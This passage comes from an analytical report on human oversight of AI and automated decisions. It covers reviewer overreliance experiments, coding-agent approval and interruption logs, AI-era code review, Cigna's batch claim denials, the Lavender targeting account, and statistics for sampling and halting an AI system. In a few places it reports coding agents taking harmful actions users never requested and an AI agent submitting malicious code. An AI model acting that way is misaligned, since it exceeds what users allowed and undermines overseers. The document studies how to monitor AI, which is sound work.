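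*Confirmation bias* (2025) offers a less encouraging explanation for such successes. It reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work and concluded that people had probably done well there partly because they knew things the AI did not. That advantage shrinks as AI systems learn more, but it should last longer for facts that never reach the AI, such as a notice pinned up in Tove's shop. The paper also tested simple ways of supporting human judges who knew that an AI was usually but not always correct, and none gave an overall advantage. In one of its two studies, judges researched the questions online and became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

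The effort a check takes also seems to matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the reading, and people accepted the AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues then ran five experiments with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze. Larger payments for being right also reduced it. This suggests that people who approve without looking are partly weighing effort against reward, as *Counting the Bandages* found with an AI reviewer that had information about the costs.

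This suggests changing what goes into Tove's case file. A paragraph about why the refunds look like fraud takes as long to verify as the case itself. A line showing that Tove posted a recall notice an hour before the first refund takes a few seconds to check, and it could reverse the decision. But somebody has to know beforehand that recall notices matter, and an operator who knew that could also tell the AI.

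*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (effect size −0.23, usually considered small). Compared with the better of the two, the combination did better when people alone outperformed the AI and worse when the AI alone outperformed people. It also tended to do worse on tasks that involved a decision.

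This fits the break-even condition for vetoes, since an AI that is right 99 times in 100 will usually be better than the person checking it. The pooled average covers many tasks and includes setups where the AI only advises a person, and better forms of cooperation may well exist. The experiments also predate current AI systems, which are more accurate. With these systems, people would make the result worse on more tasks, unless their role changes to fit what they can still contribute.

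A more accurate AI may also change how people work. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a summary of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the maths ability of 44 job applicants. According to the summary, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. If so, a better AI leaves reviewers with less to add and can also make them try less, which can make the combined decision worse.

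### Trying to fix the reviewer

The remedy that researchers discuss most is cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they can accept the AI's answer, usually by recording their own judgement first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One showed the AI's advice only after people had decided, another made them wait for it, and a third made them ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. People disliked the designs that worked best. Those who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* cites earlier work that also found that teams do worse when the AI presents its answer before the person has tried the problem.

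The heart-sound trial tested the same remedy and got a different result. One group formed a view before seeing the AI's answer, and by Neely's account this did not improve performance. In the final block, when the AI was always wrong, that group scored 52%, while the group that saw the AI first scored 65%. The trial divided only 48 physicians between the two approaches, so chance may account for some of the difference. But judging first can help only if the first judgement is reasonably reliable. When the sounds and pictures disagreed, a physician's own view may have been little better than a guess, leaving the physician inclined to rely on the AI's answer.

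A reviewer of Tove's case could have the same difficulty. If she sees only payment records, asking for her view first produces a second opinion based on the same misleading evidence. If she has the recall notice, she may reach the right answer before the word "fraud" can influence her. Several screeners in the Harvard experiment suggested giving their own view first when researchers interviewed them.

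Presenting both sides looks more promising, although the evidence is recent and thin. In *Evaluating the False Trust*, only presenting arguments both for and against the AI's answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In one study in *Confirmation bias*, arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not enough to give the method an overall advantage. For Tove, the screen would have to show the best case that the refunds were honest. An AI that had never considered a recall might not be able to write that case.

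Some evidence supports having reviewers practice with known errors. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although this didn't fully solve the problem. Experiencing an error seems to teach people something that a warning doesn't. This could explain why 20 hours of instruction left the physicians in Pakistan vulnerable, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

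An operator could continue the practice after training by mixing seeded errors into the daily queue. A researcher interviewed by the HBS AI Institute has proposed testing whether carefully calibrated errors keep reviewers alert without reducing efficiency or trust too much. The findings on rare targets give a reason to expect some benefit, though reviewers would spend part of their limited time on planted errors.

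Making people answerable for their decisions can help too. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their simulated cockpit again and found that participants made fewer errors of both kinds when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Employers should not expect the same result from holding reviewers accountable for speed, since that gives reviewers no reason to look harder.

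A newer paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), studied what it calls "cognitive surrender" by giving people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the first experiment, in which 359 participants in a laboratory and 81 online solved seven puzzles alone or with a chatbot. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 when the chatbot was wrong. In a further experiment, the researchers paid people for each correct answer and gave them immediate feedback. People did better, but the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered their accuracy.

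The chatbot made many errors on the puzzles, so people learned from quick feedback to doubt it. If an AI erred in one of every hundred rulings, the same feedback would mostly show reviewers that it was right, and the findings of Caruso and colleagues suggest that this could make them slower to object.

### From an hour in the laboratory to a year on the job

Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two, while reviewing is an ongoing job. People in the Harvard experiment judged between 10 and 30 submissions in a session of 60 to 90 minutes, including 12 minutes of training. A session that short can show a loss of attention, but not the slow loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues expect in people who only oversee. It also can't show how reviewers might improve over time. After a year, a reviewer might know that the AI is poor at recalls and birthday gifts, and go straight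 to the evidence that matters in those cases.

Laboratory experiments also make AI errors common so that a few participants see enough of them to measure. The AI was wrong in half the cases that one group of physicians in Pakistan saw, and in every case of the last heart-sound block. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each case, with an AI that errs on 1% of rulings, would see about one wrong ruling every 50 minutes. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, the laboratory results probably overstate how many she would catch. Anthropic's study, with a single dangerous command in a session, came closer to her situation and found the lowest catch rate.

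The experimental setting could push the results either way. Physicians who know they are being watched may try harder than they would at the end of a normal shift. But a wrong answer about a recorded heartbeat injures no one, and Anthropic's testers couldn't damage anything they owned, so a reviewer who has met traders like Tove may care more about the outcome than a paid volunteer does.

An employer also decides what reviewers gain from paying attention, which short experiments barely test. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that motivating people to oversee AI can become harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Experimenters can pay people for each right answer, but an employer who can't tell a diligent reviewer's record from an idle one's doesn't know whom to reward.

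These experiments also gave the person affected no way to report a mistake. The reviewers had to find the AI's mistake themselves in a prompt, a recording or a written case. In the invented world, Tove can report the mistake and attach the recall notice. A reviewer who would have missed it in a queue of 960 cases might catch it easily once Tove had pointed it out.

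## Records and investigations of reviewers at work

Records of ordinary work cover months instead of the hour an experiment takes, and the people in them have their own files, patients and money at stake. But unlike experiments, these records seldom show which decisions were wrong.

### Approval prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code normally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, until Anthropic made an automated check the default for most subscribers in August 2026. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%. The company has not explained the rise, which could come from growing trust, a better agent, a different mix of users or a different way of counting.

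Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users click through by reflex, though it adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Like any low override rate, the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are approving by reflex.

Its figure for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, about thirteen times the rate for single commands. A plan arrives once, in prose, before the work begins, whereas a command interrupts the work and may mean little to someone who can't read shell code. But users don't need to be vigilant to notice that a plan isn't what they wanted, and many rejections may only express a preference for another approach. The 39% suggests that users read plans, but it is little evidence of whether they would spot a dangerous step in one.

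If the same holds in the invented online world, the operator might benefit more from asking a person to review rules than individual decisions. Someone deciding once whether forty refunds in an evening should count as fraud may well realize that a product recall could explain them, but she may miss this when reviewing her four-hundredth suspension of the day.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

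The 97% covers only the prompts that still appear under these settings. The people who see them could be careful users who want to be asked, or users who haven't found the setting. If routine commands no longer trigger a prompt, the commands that still do should be the unusual ones, and near-total approval of those would be more worrying.

Switching the prompts off does have one advantage over approving them unread, because it leaves an accurate record. Nobody reviewing the session later will believe that a person checked each command, so the user is less likely to become one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

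Anthropic has tried to measure harm as well as clicks. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how much damage the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The rate was 2.4% in sessions where the company's classifier approved actions.

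The gap fits the result of the company's study with 1,053 testers, but the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The safety systems also selected the sessions, and if they flagged harmless ones more readily in one mode, the percentages would differ even if users and the classifier were equally good at stopping harm. Anthropic published the figures to support a change in its product.

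A smaller set of cases shows why catch rates are hard to get from logs. To test its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than its user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so vetoes did stop some of them. But the collection can't show what share of dangerous actions employees refuse, because it leaves out any action that an employee approved and nobody later questioned.

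### Watching instead of approving

A user can supervise an agent by approving each step or by letting it run and interrupting when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked both practices among Claude Code users who had signed up after September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

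Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have shifted from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something needs correcting.

This is plausible. A programmer who watches the agent's output can compare a sequence of actions with what she wanted, whereas a single prompt shows one command out of context. Software also suits this kind of supervision because people can run and test the code before they release it, as Anthropic notes.

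But some of the rise in interruptions would be expected even if people were paying less attention. A user who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse the next prompt. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is the only veto she has left, and the agent runs longer before it stops on its own. The total number of refusals and interruptions per task would show whether she now objects more often overall, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

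Anthropic had Claude sort a large sample of interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. If those shares held among experienced users, they would be correcting the agent or telling it something in about 3% of turns. Much of that is ordinary collaboration, and interrupting to mention a forgotten file doesn't show that a user would notice password theft.

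Another explanation for the rise, suggested by Anthropic, is that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The two groups may also be different kinds of people. Anyone who completed 750 sessions within five months of signing up averaged at least five a day, which few beginners will ever do, so some of the apparent change in habits may come from casual users dropping out of the comparison.

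The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. That doesn't settle the question either, since most turns last under a minute and presumably go well. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so there may just have been less to correct.

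On the whole, the records fit a change of method better than plain neglect, because people who had stopped caring would have no reason to interrupt more. Nobody has established whether the new method works better. That would require counting the harmful actions that got through under each method on similar tasks.

A user who watches an agent work can interrupt it before its next action, but can't stop one it has already taken. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a late correction would usually be good enough. For irreversible actions, watching gives the user a weaker veto than reading every prompt, but a stronger one than approving every prompt without reading it.

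In the same data, humans were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Claude classified the actions and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so both figures are probably too high. People were least involved in the work that is hardest to check afterwards. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes unworkable when there are hundreds.

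A programmer who watches one agent also knows what she asked it to do, unlike a reviewer of Tove's suspension. In the invented world, she is most like the supervisor who watches the whole system and can switch off the fraud rule. Her habits are some encouragement for that role, but they are much less relevant to the reviewers with a queue, who see a stranger's case once, for half a minute.

### Code review when output doubles

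Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reads before it becomes part of the software. The colleague can refuse it, so code review is a veto, and one with a long history and good records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI.

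The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

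| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers read somewhat more code than before, but the company produced far more than they could read. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. Applied to those volumes, the percentages imply that the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

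The researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, which one might have expected if human review had been catching many serious faults. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, which the researchers treat as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

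This could mean that the lost reviews had not been catching much, that the AI reviewers caught the same faults, or that the measures are too coarse. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and that they can't rule out harm to quality. People also have to notice that a change was bad before they undo it. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults, so the number of undone changes could stay low even if quality fell.

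The researchers say that the company they studied is a favourable case, since it gave its engineers AI tools without spending limits and had many new projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a broader sample of code, from 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI received a formal review from another person. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI.

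Comments fell much further than reviews. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on code in early 2024. On other changes the figure was 46%. A general shortage of attention explains this pattern better than laxity about AI-written code alone, because comments fell on the other changes too, though some of those may have contained AI-written code that left no trace.

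Smaller comparisons give mixed results. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging, comparing work by the same author in the same month and adjusting for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from coding agents merged faster on average than human ones, perhaps because agents get smaller, better-defined jobs, but those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted work by contributors who did not own the code they were changing got through faster and with less scrutiny than that of core members, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI.

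A missing review in the log doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a maintainer may look through a small change and merge it without writing anything. Similarly, an approval without comments could mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found no fault, or that they approved it without really reading it.

Individual vetoes can still stop something serious. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer rejected malicious code that an AI agent had submitted.

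### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when a drug might interact badly with another or when a dose looks wrong. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of them. In 2020 Tahmina Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates of 46% to 96%, nearly the same range as fourteen years earlier.

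The coding agent's users accept nearly everything it proposes, while doctors dismiss alerts, but both responses let people get on with their work. If that is why people choose them, deference to machines explains less of the 97% than it seems to, and the most important thing about a reviewer's screen is which answer takes less effort. In Tove's case, upholding the suspension is easier if only reversals need a written report. The records aren't a direct test of this idea, and experiments show that people defer to a machine's advice even when they have time to spare.

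Dismissing an alert is often the right thing to do. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians looked back at overridden alerts and judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The share also varied widely with the kind of alert. A doctor learns nothing from a warning about an interaction that the patient has tolerated for years, and after enough of these she may stop reading before she reaches a warning that matters.

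Unlike the logs of coding agents, these studies include a later judgement of whether the person was right. Such judgements are slow and expensive to obtain, because qualified people must reread the files, and they are still opinions. But they distinguish a doctor who dismisses ninety useless alerts from one who dismisses ninety alerts of all kinds, which an override rate alone can't do. An operator could have experienced staff reassess a few hundred of its reviewers' decisions in the same way.

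### Claim denials at Cigna

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

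The system, called PxDx, compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on an approved list, the system marks the claim for denial, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches. Former employees said that the doctors did not see patient records. One described the job as "click and submit" and said that fifty cases took about ten seconds. PxDx is a lookup table, not a modern AI model, but the doctor is in the same position as someone reviewing an AI's output.

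A spreadsheet showed that one Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending ten minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 50,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for around 156 doctors.

Cigna had a financial reason to avoid full reviews. Former executives told ProPublica that a normal denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the file, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, and that paying cheap claims had been less expensive. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, less than a full review of each denial could have cost.

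The duty to have a doctor review each denial therefore offered a chance to catch mistakes and, as long as the insurer honoured it, made small denials unprofitable, so patients got their money. Batch signatures removed the cost of review while keeping the doctor's name on the letter. In the invented world, a duty to spend ten minutes on every suspension would also protect traders like Tove, even if the reviewers were mediocre, partly because the operator would suspend fewer of them.

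Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject cases without examining them. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. It declined to answer more detailed questions. A former executive disputed Cigna's explanation of why it created the system, because the company had been paying these claims before the system existed.

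The documents are good evidence of how long doctors took, since the company's own records cover hundreds of thousands of cases, but they don't show how many of the denials were wrong. A denial for a test that the patient's plan doesn't cover is correct whether the doctor spends a second or an hour on it. ProPublica described one clear error. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had a blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 for it.

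When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor looked at the case and upheld the denial on the grounds that van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, which he could hardly have had without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. If the second doctor applied the same rule as the first, more time per case may not have been enough to prevent the denial.

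Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. A low number of appeals doesn't show that the denials were correct, because many people will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of appealing.

Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some claims and let others proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). According to Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge*, he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Courthouse News reported that the surviving claims concern unfair competition and the insurer's duty under federal employee benefits law to follow the terms of the plan.

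Those terms required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors control PxDx. The judge disagreed, writing that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

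Cigna's argument resembles the idea that people can control a system through its design, without a veto on each case. A doctor who thinks carefully about which tests belong on the list may do patients more good than one who signs fifty denials in ten seconds. The judge rejected the argument because of what this plan promised. If a plan openly said that a list drawn up by doctors would decide small claims, the insurer's position under the contract would be different, though state laws on medical review might still prohibit this.

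The judge ruled before any trial, so he decided only whether the patients' allegations, if true, would amount to a breach. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its handling of the claims broke the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. Like the drivers in the Uber case, the patients depend on a court to find out how much the company's reviewers did.

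It is unclear how typical Cigna is. Insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems existed across the industry, and the doctor who developed PxDx said his team had built one like it at UnitedHealthcare, which did not directly say whether it uses such a system. But journalists tend to investigate companies where someone has leaked records, and nobody has a reason to leak records from a company whose doctors read every file. The 1.2-second figure is therefore strong evidence about one process at one insurer, but not about the average insurer.

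### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious allegation of rubber-stamping concerns people whom a machine marked for death. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

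One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's name meant that the system had made a mistake. The check could not catch cases where the system had confused a man with a militant who had the same name or had once owned the phone he was using.

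The army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to make sure it complies with international law and the army's own directives.

The army described its rules and the officers described what they did, so a written duty to examine every target and a habit of spending 20 seconds on each can both be true. The judges in the Uber case had to deal with a similar gap between procedure and practice. Abraham had testimony but no log like Cigna's spreadsheet, so his report can't show whether 20 seconds was usual across the army or the pace of a few officers in the busiest weeks. The account is hard to dismiss because the officers took personal risks to speak and several described similar practices, but people who approach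 a journalist are seldom a random sample of their colleagues.

In this case, the short checks seem to have been a choice about how much care the decision deserved, because the number of cases doesn't explain them. Ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 26 people at eight hours a day. Properly examining a military target surely takes more than ten minutes, and the officers were working under the pressure of war. Still, a state could find a few hundred analysts for decisions about killing, and the officers described a demand for more targets, not a shortage of people to check them.

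According to the officers, the army allowed them to rely on Lavender's list after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. Commanders could tell from the sample that roughly one name in ten was wrong, but a 20-second check that a name was a man's had little chance of identifying the wrong ones.

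## Checking a random sample

Checking a sample of several hundred names from Lavender's list gave an estimate of the system's error rate. If 50 of 500 sampled names were wrong, the error rate for the whole list was probably between about 7% and 13%. According to the officers, the result was treated as permission to keep using the list, but it could equally have been a reason to withdraw it.

Sampling means reviewing a random selection of the AI's decisions to judge them as a whole. The reviewer uses the sample to decide whether the AI keeps running, and in what form. She is then vetoing the system rather than single decisions, and she leaves nearly all of those alone.

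### What 3,000 rulings can show

If the operator of the invented online world draws 3,000 of the day's million rulings at random and reviewers spend five minutes on each, the work takes 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 31 people. Giving every ruling 30 seconds would take more than a thousand people.

If 1% of the AI's rulings are wrong and the reviewers recognise every wrong one they check, they will find about 30 a day. The count will vary by chance, falling between 25 and 35 on about two days in three. On a day when they find exactly 30, the operator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is between about 0.7% and 1.4%, or 7,000 to 14,000 wrong rulings.

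The margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1))

where *p* is the error rate, *n* the number of rulings reviewed and *N* the total number. Only the last factor depends on the total. It is 0.9985 for a million rulings and 0.99998 for a hundred million, so the margin is about 0.36 percentage points either way. The same 31 people could measure an AI that made a hundred times as many decisions. To halve the margin, on the other hand, the operator would need four times as many reviews.

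If the AI's error rate is *p*, the chance that reviewers find no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* cases without an error, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A sample of 3,000 with no errors therefore suggests a rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrong rulings a day. By the same rule, the 31 reviewers would have to find no errors for 1,000 days to show that the AI errs less than once in a million rulings.

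*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a way to get a more precise estimate from the same number of human reviews. An AI judge rates the items and people rate some of them, but the goal is still to estimate the human ratings. If the judge's ratings account for half of the variation in the human ones, 3,000 human reviews give about as precise an estimate as 6,000 would without the judge. Accounting for half of the variation is hard when errors are rare. In the invented world, the judge would have to flag about 70% of the wrong rulings and only about 0.3% of the right ones.

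### When to halt the system

A sample works as a veto only if the operator has decided what result would halt the AI. Suppose the operator halts it whenever reviewers find 47 or more errors in the day's 3,000 cases. If the error rate is still 1%, chance alone will trigger a halt on about one day in 430. If the rate has doubled to 2%, the operator will halt the AI the same day about 96% of the time. Raising the threshold to 49 reduces false alarms to about one day in 1,200, and the operator would still catch a doubling the same day about 94% of the time. The right threshold depends on how much harm a needless halt does, including the fraud that goes unpunished while the AI is stopped.

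Reviewers can halt the AI as soon as they find the 47th error. The count of errors can only go up, so this produces no more false alarms than checking the total at the end of the day. If a fault pushes the error rate to 10%, the 47th error will turn up after about 470 cases, or 75 minutes into the shift.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, traces such methods to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed them for quality control. His approach weighs the evidence after each observation and stops once the evidence is strong enough. If a test of this kind were set to tell a 2% error rate from a 1% rate, with the same risks of a wrong verdict as the 47-error rule, it would need about 1,450 cases on average to detect a doubling. On an ordinary day, it would clear the AI after about 1,000 cases. The operator would then have a less precise estimate of the error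 rate and no information about rulings made after the test ended.

A slow decline is harder to detect. If the error rate gradually rises to 1.3%, the AI makes 3,000 more wrong rulings a day, but the daily rule triggers on only about one day in nine. The operator could add a second rule that halts the AI if the 21,000 cases sampled in a week contain 254 or more errors. This would catch the same rise in about 88% of weeks, with a false alarm roughly once in 600 weeks.

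Few organisations seem to work this way. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after release. They want monitors to use formal statistical tests, one for changes in the incoming data and another for worse performance. In the invented world, a festival might bring in thousands of new traders, and the operator would want to know about that change in the data even before the AI's error rate changed.

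### People the sample doesn't reach

Tove's suspension has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample. If 5,000 of the day's suspensions are wrong, reviewers see about 15 of them and the other 4,985 stand. Sampling helps those traders only if the operator learns from the 15, changes the rule and reopens the earlier cases.

A random sample also misses most rare, severe errors. If 20 of the million rulings each day wrongly wipe out a resident's savings, the chance that a day's sample includes even one is about 6%. After a month the operator would probably have seen at least one, but by then 600 residents would have lost their money.

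Stratified sampling partly solves this problem. The operator divides the rulings into groups, draws a set number from each, and weights the results to represent the whole. A purely random sample of 3,000 rulings includes about 150 suspensions, enough to measure the error rate for suspensions to within about 4.8 percentage points. If reviewers instead check 1,000 suspensions and 2,000 other rulings, the margin of error for suspensions falls to about 1.9 points. The margin for all rulings also falls slightly, from 0.36 to 0.32 points, because the errors are concentrated among suspensions.

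The operator has to know which groups matter before drawing the sample, because sampling formulas don't identify them. For example, stratifying by language takes little extra work, but someone first has to suspect that the AI does worse with residents who write in a minority language.

### Reviewers who don't know the AI's answer

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every wrong ruling. Reviewers who see the AI's verdict first may defer to it. If they catch only 60% of errors, they will report 18 on an average day, and the operator will believe that the error rate is 0.6%. If the true rate then doubles, they will report about 36, and the 47-error rule will detect the doubling on about 4% of days instead of 96%. An operator who knew the usual count was 18 could lower the threshold to 32, which would detect the doubling on about three-quarters of days.

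Vetoing correct rulings distorts the result even more than missing errors does. Reviewers with a 5% false veto rate would mark about 149 correct rulings as wrong. Together with the 18 real errors, that gives an estimated error rate of 5.6%, and the operator would halt a system that works well every day. Most reviewers working alone are therefore probably not accurate enough to measure an AI that is right 99% of the time. A second person could reread the disputed rulings, which would take about 14 hours a day at five minutes each.

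In a blind review, the reviewer judges each case without seeing the AI's ruling, so they can't defer to it. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used this method to check an AI's labels on 19,405 research publications. A human reviewed a sample of 1,000, stratified to match the sources of the whole collection, without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. From the errors in the sample, the researchers calculated that they should multiply one of the AI's main counts by about 0.415. This corrected the total but didn't show which of the unsampled labels were wrong.

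Blind review doesn't catch mistakes caused by misleading records. An operator looking at Tove's payment records would judge the suspension correct, so the sample would understate the error rate by missing mistakes that people and the AI share. Reviewers therefore need more evidence than the AI had, which might mean writing to Tove to ask about the refunds.

### Seeded errors in airport security

Blind review of a sample measures how well the AI performs, and adding deliberate errors to the sample measures how well the reviewers catch them. Airports have long tested screeners in a similar way. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan to introduce such tests to keep screeners diligent and record how they responded.

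Researchers have since used the records to study screeners at work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which the share of planted items that busy screeners detected fell by 2% after ten minutes, then declined faster as the shift went on.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the studies described here. It covers 1,199,838 planted threats and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software put a threat into about 2.9% of cabin bags. The researchers wanted to know how many planted threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones.

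A reliability of 0.7 required about 100 planted threats per screener. At that level, which is adequate for a first impression or for comparing groups, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the last half-year, 0.9 would have required 728 planted threats per screener, more than anyone had seen. Scores had risen so much that most screeners scored about the same, either because they had become more skilled or had grown familiar with the images.

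Buser and colleagues also compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener's odds of passing a covert test were nearly half again as high for each standard deviation increase in their score on planted threats. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted ones. So a reviewer who catches 90% of seeded errors probably catches less than 90% of real ones.

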